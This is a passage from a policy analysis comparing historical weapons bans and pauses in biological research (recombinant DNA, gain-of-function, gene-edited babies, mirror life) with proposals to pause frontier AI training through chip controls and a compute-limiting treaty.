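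Mahley's argument is strongest for a small programme in a few rooms of a large laboratory. A Soviet-style organisation with dozens of sites would have had much more to hide, and inspections could have worried its managers without finding every weapon. But Iraq's experience supports Mahley. Iraq secretly made biological weapons in the 1980s and, by its own account, had armed 25 missiles with them by the end of 1990. UN inspectors worked there for years after the 1991 Gulf War, but Davis wrote in 1999 that they still did not know the programme's true scale.

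### Weapons that worked and that armies gave up

In 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, which many armies could have built but none had used in war. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, reported no violation by any party and no use of such a weapon in war by any country. Such early bans are rare, according to *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a review by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares. Most weapons bans have followed visible harm.

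Blinding lasers are better evidence of restraint than weather weapons because the technology was within reach. But armies gave up little under the ban. They may still use lasers for aiming and lasers that dazzle people temporarily, as American troops did at checkpoints in Iraq. The protocol also does not cover accidental blinding by a laser used for another purpose. As Crootof observes, an army may use a laser to kill a soldier but not one designed to blind him, which makes little moral sense.

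Expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body and make a larger wound, are a less familiar example. Governments at The Hague agreed in 1899 not to use them in war. Scharre and Lamberth point out that police officers and hunters prefer them because they stop a target more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander, though Royse dismissed them as inefficient. Most armies have kept to the ban for over a century without inspections. The United States did not join it and has used the bullets in some hostage rescues and counterterrorism operations, but not generally.

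Both bans show that armies can give up a useful weapon, but in each case the army kept something that did nearly the same job. Governments had no such substitute when they tried to restrict submarine warfare. Treaties of the 1930s required a submarine to warn a merchant ship and provide for the crew's safety before sinking it. To obey, the submarine had to surface, and the merchant ship could then ram it or radio for help. Germany ordered its crews to follow the rules on the day Britain declared war in 1939, but began relaxing them within weeks. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered its submarines to attack Japanese shipping without restriction.

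Scharre and Lamberth suspect that a complete ban on submarines might have held up better, because navies would not have had them in peacetime and there would have been no rules on their use to bend. Britain proposed a complete ban in 1921–22, but France and other countries refused.

### Poison gas

Gas is a harder test than lasers or bullets because armies used it heavily in the First World War. It still has military value, since even the threat of it makes soldiers fight in masks that restrict their breathing and vision. Some scholars counter that powerful states have better weapons and would gain little from gas.

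Early attempts at a ban failed. The 1899 declaration covered gas delivered in projectiles, so Germany released it from canisters instead. A 1925 protocol banned chemical weapons in war, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union said they would no longer be bound if an enemy broke it, so the ban worked partly through the threat of retaliation. In the Second World War, Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale but did not use it against powers that could retaliate in kind.

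Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an organisation to check compliance. It is based in The Hague, has 193 member states, and inspects chemical plants, investigates alleged attacks, and verifies that members destroy their stockpiles and weapons factories (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Scharre and Lamberth consider the convention generally successful, and most states have refrained from using chemical weapons on the battlefield.

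Syria broke the ban by using chemical weapons in its civil war and failed to comply with the inspectors. The other members suspended some of Syria's rights. Scharre and Lamberth think President Bashar al-Assad used gas because he had no reason to fear retaliation. Inspectors could gather evidence against him but could not make another government act on it.

### Nuclear programmes that states abandoned

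Nuclear weapons work. Around 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have them within a few decades, but only nine do today. According to Maas's list, states gave up most of the nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered.

Much of the credit usually goes to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. It allows five countries to keep their weapons, and every other member promises not to acquire any. In return, those members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian materials stay in civilian use. Scharre and Lamberth write that the treaty is credited with ending or containing the nuclear ambitions of countries including Libya, Syria, South Korea, Iran and South Africa.

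It took more than the treaty to stop these countries. South Korea depended on American troops for its defence, and Washington suggested it might end that protection unless Seoul stopped its programme. South Africa dismantled its six bombs as its wars with its neighbours ended and its government sought to end its international isolation. Libya gave up its programme after years of sanctions. Syria's programme ended when Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in 2007.

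Wasil and colleagues describe Iran's case in more detail. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme and accept closer inspections in exchange for economic relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first but, without the promised relief, later reduced its compliance.

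These cases are the strongest evidence against the view that states never give up a decisive weapon. But in most of them, outsiders offered protection or relief, or threatened punishment, and had to keep doing so. None of the five countries that the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons has given them up. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew.

It is also uncertain how much credit the treaty deserves. The forecast of 25 to 30 nuclear states may have been too high. Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of the treaty's success to the difficulty of building a bomb, and note that a similar arrangement to limit missiles and drones has struggled because drones became easy to make. Political conditions mattered too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports an argument that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and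 both saw an advantage in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries.

### How often agreements include checks

Many arms control agreements lack the inspections found in the chemical and nuclear treaties. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four groups by their level of oversight. In the first group, an independent body checks what states do. In the second, states report on themselves without verification, and in the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The fourth group has no oversight and contains nearly 40 percent of the agreements, or about 50. The ENMOD Convention would probably belong in the third group, since its parties can consult and complain.

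Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to Wasil and colleagues, the two countries had paused inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them and suspended its participation in 2023. Both governments promised at the time to respect the limits on numbers, but it became harder for each to confirm that the other was doing so.

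Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Their figures cannot prove this, because they cover how governments designed agreements, not whether anyone obeyed them. The figures also come from a two-day research event, and they group bans on weapons nobody wanted with limits on thousands of warheads. An agreement without oversight may be weak, or it may cover something so visible or unattractive that nobody thought inspections were worth the trouble.

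### Why some bans broke

The biological and chemical weapons bans both cover weapons that people regard with horror, and both forbid development. The Soviet government broke the biological ban because it thought the weapons valuable and could hide the work in ordinary-looking laboratories. Syria used gas against people who could not retaliate with it. The bans on blinding lasers and expanding bullets have needed no inspectors, because armies had good substitutes and little reason to cheat.

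Verification therefore seems to matter most when a weapon is attractive and easy to hide. Even then, inspectors may not be the first to find a breach. A journalist exposed Popeye, defectors exposed Biopreparat, and an opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear work. Inspectors were more useful afterwards, when they knew where to look. A ban on a valuable weapon also needs governments willing to reward compliance or punish a breach, as the nuclear cases show.

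There are too few cases to turn this into a reliable rule. If each of Crootof's eight traits is either present or absent, there are

2⁸ = 256 possible combinations,

and she had nine kinds of weapon or warfare to learn from. Many different theories would fit so few examples. One of her traits, the commitment of the states concerned, is also close to being another name for success.

States that want a weapon often stay out of the treaty that bans it. According to Scharre and Lamberth, no party to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions had used them by 2022, but Russia, China and the United States had never joined, and Russia was using them in Ukraine. The parties' record may mainly show that the ban attracted countries with little need for the weapon.

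The biological case also supports Maas's warning against assuming that an abandoned weapon would never have worked. Two governments with large nuclear arsenals assessed biological weapons at about the same time, and one closed its programme while the other employed tens of thousands of people to build a bigger one.

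## Whether biological research has been paused against strong incentives

Governments negotiate weapons bans, but scientists and their funders have called many of the halts in biological research, sometimes stopping experiments they wanted to do themselves. The best-known cases concern recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research, cloned or gene-edited babies, and mirror life. Each is evidence of restraint only if somebody had a strong reason to continue the research, such as money, scientific credit or national advantage.

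### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Bacteria that take it in will copy it and may make the protein it encodes, such as a human hormone. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene and contacted Berg to insist that the work stop. According to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), Berg at first saw no real danger. Mertz gave up the experiment, and Berg later agreed to wait because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

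Others carried on, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had shown that bacteria would copy foreign DNA. They soon showed the same for frog genes, working with John Morrow, another of Berg's students. Worried colleagues appealed to Philip Handler of the National Academy of Sciences, who had condemned weather weapons the year before, and Handler asked Berg for advice.

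On 26 July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria drug resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would join genes from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Berg's group wrote that work with other animal DNA should "not be undertaken lightly", but did not ask anyone to stop it. Many scientists protested, yet everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

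The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict rules, and they kept a few experiments off limits. They mostly discussed laboratory safety. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session to leave aside military uses and the genetic engineering of people.

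The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. These matched each type of experiment to a level of precaution, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. Some experiments also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. Federal, state and local legislators proposed their own controls, but none became law, according to the National Library of Medicine. NIH could still enforce its guidelines because it paid for the vast majority of the projects and could withdraw the money.

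Within a few years researchers had found the dangers to be minimal, and NIH relaxed the guidelines but never abolished them. They still apply to institutions that receive its money, according to a comparison published by NIH (2026). In August 2026 the agency proposed a replacement that would cover natural disease agents as well as engineered ones and reduce the paperwork for low-risk work (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

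### The race for insulin

The commercial incentive grew during the moratorium. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that bacteria might one day produce insulin for people with diabetes. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patents, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to apply for one. Cohen and Boyer both signed Berg's letter in July, and Stanford filed the application in November. Few people at Asilomar knew about the application. In April 1976, before NIH had issued its guidelines, Boyer and a young investor, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech.

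Several laboratories were soon racing to clone the insulin gene, and not everyone followed the rules. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. His group discovered the breach on 4 February but kept studying the bacteria for several weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

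Genentech found a lawful way to avoid most of the guidelines without giving up its goal. The guidelines required the highest level of containment for cloning the natural human insulin gene, and Boyer did not want to work in such a laboratory, so he hired chemists to build an artificial gene. Most of the rules did not apply to a gene that chemists had assembled, because they were a response to the danger of unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA. In December 1977 the company announced that it had used this method to make a different human hormone, somatostatin. American regulators approved insulin made by bacteria in 1982, and a large biotechnology industry followed.

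This history supports the common objection that Asilomar regulated research and did not halt it. Berg's letter covered two types of experiment, and its signatories always expected the work to restart, so the pause is poor evidence that scientists will give up something valuable for good. It is better evidence that rival researchers can stop together for a while, without a law or inspectors, to agree on safety rules. These researchers had some reason to cheat, because the first to succeed would get the scientific credit. But the pause lasted only seven months, and nobody fell behind as long as everyone waited.

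It is also hard to say why the rules were later relaxed, because the evidence of safety and the money to be made were both growing. If the experiments had turned out to be dangerous, NIH would have had to hold back a new industry, and we can't tell from this case whether it would have succeeded.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research has led to longer halts. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, announced that they had altered bird flu viruses to spread between mammals. Supporters thought such work could show which natural strains to watch, while critics feared that an accident or theft could start a pandemic.

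In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily, and later let some of the projects resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. In 2024 the government combined this review with its older rules on dual-use biology in a single policy.

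That policy lasted a year. An executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told the White House science office to write stricter rules. The office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason magazine (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The new rules finally appeared in July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They ban federal funding for research that aims to produce any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a disease agent more harmful, helping it spread, and bringing back an extinct one. The ban applies to any biological agent, whereas earlier policies relied mainly on lists of agents. If a project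 might lead to one of the outcomes but is not expected to, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it.

Enforcement depends on written declarations and financial penalties. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and their universities must certify the answers. Those who break the rules can lose their grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, they may also face claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained by deception.

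Projects that officials had flagged under the 2025 order were to stay paused until agencies issued detailed guidance and set up the review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy allows 120 days for guidance in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. A suspension lasting until the later date would run 20 months.

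Scientists called the 1974 moratorium themselves, whereas the government imposed these halts and kept them in place for years at the institutions it funded. But there was no strong commercial incentive to continue the experiments. They were meant to yield knowledge about future epidemics, and no company had a large business that depended on them.

### Whom a funding condition binds

A funding condition works because the recipient wants the next grant. An academic biologist usually needs public money for staff and equipment, and a university has far more at stake than any one project. Suppose that a university receives $300 million a year in federal grants for the life sciences, and that a donor offers one of its laboratories $2 million for a risky experiment. The 2026 policy does not forbid the university to accept. However, the university must look for such work and report it to its main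 federal funder every year. If it hid the experiment and lost its eligibility for five years, the cost could reach

5 × $300 million = $1.5 billion,

or 750 times the donation. Few university administrators would take that risk.

A start-up funded by venture capital has no grants to lose. The policy "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal money to adopt similar precautions, and warned that those that did not might find it harder to get federal funds or contracts later. That warning will matter little to a company that never intends to apply. The U.S. government acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new law.

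Foreign laboratories are mostly out of reach for the same reason. NIH had helped pay for Fouchier's work in Rotterdam as well as Kawaoka's, so an American decision could affect a Dutch group. NIH has no such influence over scientists whose own governments pay them. The 2026 policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", so the United States gives up any influence that the money might have given it there.

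The NIH guidelines of the 1970s had the same weakness. At an NIH hearing in 1976, some critics complained that the guidelines would not bind research that the government did not sponsor. Cohen answered similar worries by saying that Stanford would require companies licensing its patent to follow the guidelines. But Reimers had already conceded in a letter to NIH that the main safeguard was the responsible conduct of scientists, not patent rights.

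### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Laws that apply to everyone can restrict private clinics and companies. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many countries banned reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with nearly the same genes as an existing person. Britain passed a specific ban in 2001. The United States has no federal law against it, though some states ban it. A 2005 United Nations General Assembly declaration against human cloning is not binding. Nobody is known to have cloned a baby.

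*Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists at a Japanese symposium in 2025 cited human cloning as a rare case of a successful international ban. The term "international ban" overstates what is a patchwork of national laws. The participants also noted that cloning had limited benefits to weigh against the ethical objections. Early animal cloning failed far more often than it succeeded, so anyone who tried it on people could have expected miscarriages and sick children.

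Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that future generations can inherit. It is a more serious test because the tools are cheap and many laboratories can use them. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and China prosecuted him for "illegal medical practices" and imprisoned him for three years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. In 2019 a group of prominent scientists called for a moratorium, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime.

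One determined researcher was enough to break an informal agreement among scientists, and his punishment came too late to prevent the births. The punishment may have deterred others, but perhaps also few people wanted to copy him, because HIV can be prevented in much simpler ways.

American restrictions on heritable editing and gain-of-function research are both conditions on public money, but those on heritable editing reach further because they bind companies. Since late 2015 Congress has repeatedly used the annual budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop the agency from considering any trial that involves embryos with heritable edits, and companies cannot lawfully run a trial without the agency's permission. A company could still look for a country with looser rules. Some observers told NPR (2025) that the American restrictions might change, given the Trump administration's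 support for deregulation and fertility treatment.

Three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, have recently explored editing embryos for use in pregnancies, according to Undark (2026). The Center for Genetics and Society reports that the first two closed within months, citing a lack of money and internal conflict. Preventive started with $30 million from backers including Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*. Cathy Tie, a founder of Manhattan Genomics, has since launched another company, Origin Genomics.

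The medical market looks small, because couples who risk passing on a serious disease can already have their embryos tested during fertility treatment and choose a healthy one. The magazine column *Gene-edited babies are the future* argues that there are very few cases in which this would not work. Manhattan Genomics replied that many couples have too few embryos to choose from. It estimated that editing could correct about 10 embryos with Huntington's disease and 35 with sickle cell disease each year among couples already having treatment. Even if each correction sold for $100,000, that would bring in

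45 × $100,000 = $4.5 million a year,

which is less than a sixth of what Preventive has raised. Parents might pay far more in total for taller or cleverer children, if anyone learned to edit such traits safely. A ban that still held then would be much stronger evidence of restraint.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed units and its DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror life would be an organism made wholly of the opposite forms. Nobody has created one, but some scientists hoped to. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded projects, some as late as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus.

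In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science*, and in an accompanying 299-page technical report, that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), they said that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria should "not be permitted", and asked funders not to support it, unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. Several of them had previously hoped to create such bacteria. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a large government grant for mirror cell research, as Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* recounts.

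The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the signatories believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have confirmed they will not fund such work. In March 2026 a scientific board that advises the UN secretary-general called the risks "extraordinarily high", and UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a global moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. But no binding international ban exists, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that many of the restrictions do not cover privately funded work.

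Some scientists think the warning went too far. Most of those who gave an opinion at one of the Japanese meetings saw no problem with creating fragile, controllable mirror cells. The evolutionary biologist Chikara Furusawa argued that an escaped mirror bacterium would be short of nutrients and slow to adapt, so the global threat was relatively low. Yoshihiro Shimizu, who had considered mirror life one of the goals of his field, wanted research to continue if containment could guarantee safety. Most participants also resisted any red line that might cover their own work.

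That last disagreement would make a ban hard to enforce. Chemists already use mirror-image molecules in medicines, and the methods for making larger ones could also bring a mirror organism closer. A ban would stop useful chemistry if it applied too early in this research, but applying it too late might leave researchers only a short step from making the organism.

Mint's columnist lists five conditions behind the pause. The scientists agreed that the harm could not be contained, there were few of them, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. No companies had invested yet, and no state had staked its prestige on being first. The columnist says all five conditions were necessary, though one case can't prove that. But the list does show how weak the incentives to continue were. The Carnegie Endowment also finds that mirror bacteria appear to lack substantial benefits.

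"Confronting risks of mirror life", the 2024 warning, put the technology at least a decade away, so we would expect no mirror organism two years later even without restraint. The evidence of restraint is that people like Adamala gave up a goal that they thought achievable and had public money to pursue.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write that this restraint could still break down. Some scientists may reject the warning or trust their own containment, and a government might imagine it could control mirror life as a weapon. They advise the United States to work with China in particular, and to promise not to create mirror life even if it suspects someone else is trying to. They consider a secret race the worst outcome, because one organism made anywhere could endanger everyone.

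### How strong the incentives were

The table gives rough judgements of the incentives in each case at the time of the halt.

| Research | Commercial value | Capable laboratories | Dependence on public funds | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Uncertain, but huge within a decade | Few, rising quickly | High in universities, low in new firms | Insulin from animals, but little for many other proteins |
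| Gain-of-function research | Small | Few, because of the containment needed | High | Partial, such as monitoring natural outbreaks |
| Reproductive cloning | Small | Uncertain, since nobody has done it | Low | Other fertility treatment |
| Heritable editing | Small for disease, perhaps large for enhancement | Many | Low | Embryo testing |
| Mirror life | Little beyond its molecules | None yet | High | Mirror molecules that chemists make directly |

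Recombinant DNA had by far the greatest commercial value, and its moratorium was the shortest. The halts that lasted for years were on work that had a small market or a good substitute. This fits the sceptical reading, although scientists could also have resumed recombinant DNA work so soon because it was less dangerous. None of these cases was a long halt to research that was both highly profitable and hard to replace.

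These pauses do count against a stronger sceptical claim, that scientists will always pursue whatever research they can. Credit and curiosity are powerful motives, but biologists have set them aside several times, usually when they could see the danger themselves and had other work to turn to. Public funders then made the pauses easier to keep by refusing to fund anyone who broke them.

### What pauses cost

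Many researchers object that a pause destroys useful knowledge. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the 2026 policy could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Infectious disease experts raise the same concern in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). The policy's broad wording gives them some reason to worry, since a cautious university may turn down harmless work to avoid a penalty. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of the research, welcomes the broad wording because no list could anticipate every dangerous experiment.

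Neither side can measure the loss, because nobody knows what the cancelled experiments would have found. Wataru Aoki, a biotechnologist who spoke at both Japanese meetings, argued that people can easily imagine the risks of a new technology but learn its benefits only by developing it. Others at the meetings warned that rules on genetic modification had proved hard to remove.

The recombinant DNA case suggests that a pause need not hold research back for long. NIH relaxed its rules, and the National Library of Medicine judges that the moratorium slowed progress only briefly. The library also says the scientists' caution did much to calm public fears, which may have spared the field a harsher law. A pause also does less harm if it leaves open other routes to the same benefits. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one mirror-image building block, and none required a mirror organism.

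A pause can prevent scientists from learning what they need to know to decide whether to end it. Researchers did not learn that recombinant DNA was fairly safe until the moratorium had ended and they had worked with it under containment. Some of the feared effects of mirror life, such as its spread through the wild, cannot be confirmed without creating it, and Kalra and colleagues warn that by the time an experiment first succeeds, it might be too late to contain the organism. Scientists can learn something from mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, but they may have to decide about mirror organisms without the kind of evidence that let NIH relax its rules on recombinant DNA.

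## How AI compares on incentives and enforcement

Most of the long halts to biological research affected work that earned little and depended on public grants. AI companies raise their own money and can sell each model while they build the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and reportedly made a profit for the second quarter in a row, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). But frontier AI needs a huge number of scarce chips, which governments can try to control, and cloud seeding had no comparable requirement.

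The table compares frontier AI with weather modification, solar geoengineering and two kinds of biological research. The entries are rough judgements.

| Feature | Weather modification | Solar geoengineering | Gain-of-function and mirror-life research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that it works | Modest for winter snow, weak for most other uses | Good for average temperature, but no large test | Altered flu viruses spread between mammals, but nobody has made a mirror organism | Strong, since customers already pay for it |
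| Profit on the way | Small fees | Almost none | Little beyond grants | Large, from each new model |
| Appropriability | Low, because rain falls on neighbours too | Low for companies, higher for large countries | Low | High, though rivals copy some of the work |
| Military value | Never verified | Uncertain | Possible, but hard to control | High, in the view of both leading powers |
| Capable actors | Many, with at least 39 countries active since 2020 | Several large countries | Few for risky flu work, none yet for mirror life | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
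| Visibility | Poor, since hostile flights look peaceful | High at full scale, low for small tests | Poor, since ordinary laboratories can do the work | High for large training runs, low for new algorithms |
| Chokepoints | None | Outdoor tests, which need local consent | Public grants | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |

### The size of the incentive

In 2024 dollars, American spending on weather-modification research peaked at about $140 million a year. The AI chipmaker Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter of 2026, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. That is

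$115.8 billion ÷ $140 million ≈ 830 times as much,

so Nvidia takes in a peak year's weather research budget about every two hours and 40 minutes.

Investment is a fairer comparison than sales, and there the gap is even wider. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are committing more than $700 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI. That is about 5,000 times the weather budget at its peak. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The same paper cites estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027.

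Investment on this scale creates resistance to a slowdown. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements commit the company to years of spending. The paper argues that investors have bet on rapid development and will not let the companies slow down. By contrast, few investors had much to lose when the US government cut its weather research.

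A pause in training would still cost much less than a ban on AI, because companies could keep selling the models they already have. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Los Angeles Times that a pause would not slow the industry's growth by much. Investors seemed less sure. On the first trading day after AI leaders called in September 2026 for a slowdown, shares fell 3 percent at Nvidia and 11 percent at SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI.

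An AI company can also refuse to serve people who do not pay, which a rainmaker cannot do, but competitors still get some of the benefit of its work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones, adopt methods that others have already tested, and sometimes steal secrets. American companies are therefore paying for part of their rivals' progress. This has not deterred them, presumably because a lead of a few months is worth so much.

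The military incentive is harder to measure. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI could greatly increase a state's power, and that the United States, China and other countries are investing in it for that reason. Restraint depends on whether governments believe this, and the United States and China apparently do. An army that gave up rainmaking could use bombs instead, but AI may improve everything from planning to cyberattacks and has no obvious substitute.

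### A supply chain with few suppliers

Cloud seeding needs little more than an aircraft and some flares, which almost any country can get. Training a frontier AI model takes far more equipment. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI had probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, one of its leading models. The training took place in a data centre larger than New York's Central Park.

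Making the chips depends on a few companies. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. A shipment of this equipment takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Other parts and materials also come from near-monopolies. China has tried to build its own complete supply chain, but Fithian thinks it is still far from succeeding.

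The finished chips are concentrated in a few places too. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). The US and Chinese governments could therefore regulate about 90 percent of it. Companies also keep records of such expensive chip purchases, partly because they can deduct the cost from their taxes.

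These facts partly address Korzekwa's worry that a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one doing harmless work. A cheat who wanted to get well beyond today's frontier would have to spend months disguising what an enormous number of chips were doing. That makes the largest projects hard to hide, though it is much less reassuring about small ones.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" of about ten years in training new frontier models. Three of its authors, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, summarised the plan in a newspaper column that Mint ran in English. It relies on the difference between training a model and inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do tasks. The two need partly different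 operations, so engineers can design a chip that is fast at inference but of little practical use for training. The plan would work in these steps:

1. The United States and China agree to pause, on condition that each can check the other. Other countries join if possible.
2. Governments stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models. They enforce this through controls on chip sales, lithography machines and materials such as refined rare earths.
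3. Factories make inference-only chips instead. Some of these might run only approved models, and a few could have a particular model built permanently into their circuits.
4. Inspectors find and register nearly all the existing chips and check that nobody is using them for prohibited training.
5. Once enough inference-only chips are available, governments phase out the old ones.

Customers could keep using approved models throughout. The proposal would also let international research centres keep some training chips for work that is declared in advance and open to inspection.

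The plan is meant to separate the useful applications of a technology from the harmful ones, which von Neumann thought impossible in 1955. Chips that cannot practically train a new model would make part of the rule self-enforcing, so inspectors would have less to check each year as the old chips disappeared.

Until then, the plan would depend heavily on inspection. Fithian admits that the tools for checking how people use existing chips are still in development. The column also warns that the pause might fail without a thorough count of those chips. It adds that the companies whose models won approval could become privileged monopolists.

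The plan also assumes that both governments want to stop, which is the hardest part to achieve. It could help two willing governments trust each other, but it gives an unwilling one no reason to join. Fithian thinks other countries could slow down a superpower that refused, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder than getting it to agree.

A single government could impose a simpler version by law. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that Washington could start by pausing training and requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers until the government had rules that would let training resume. This would be quicker than redesigning chips, but companies could return their hardware to training as soon as the order ended.

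### The draft treaty of November 2025

A year earlier, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in single arithmetic steps called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Developers could train freely below 10²² FLOP, would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could not go above 10²⁴.

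These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed maximum, to train its R1 model, which was near the frontier in 2025. The treaty would prohibit anyone from repeating that training run. The draft sets a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because the same amount of computation yields a better model each year.

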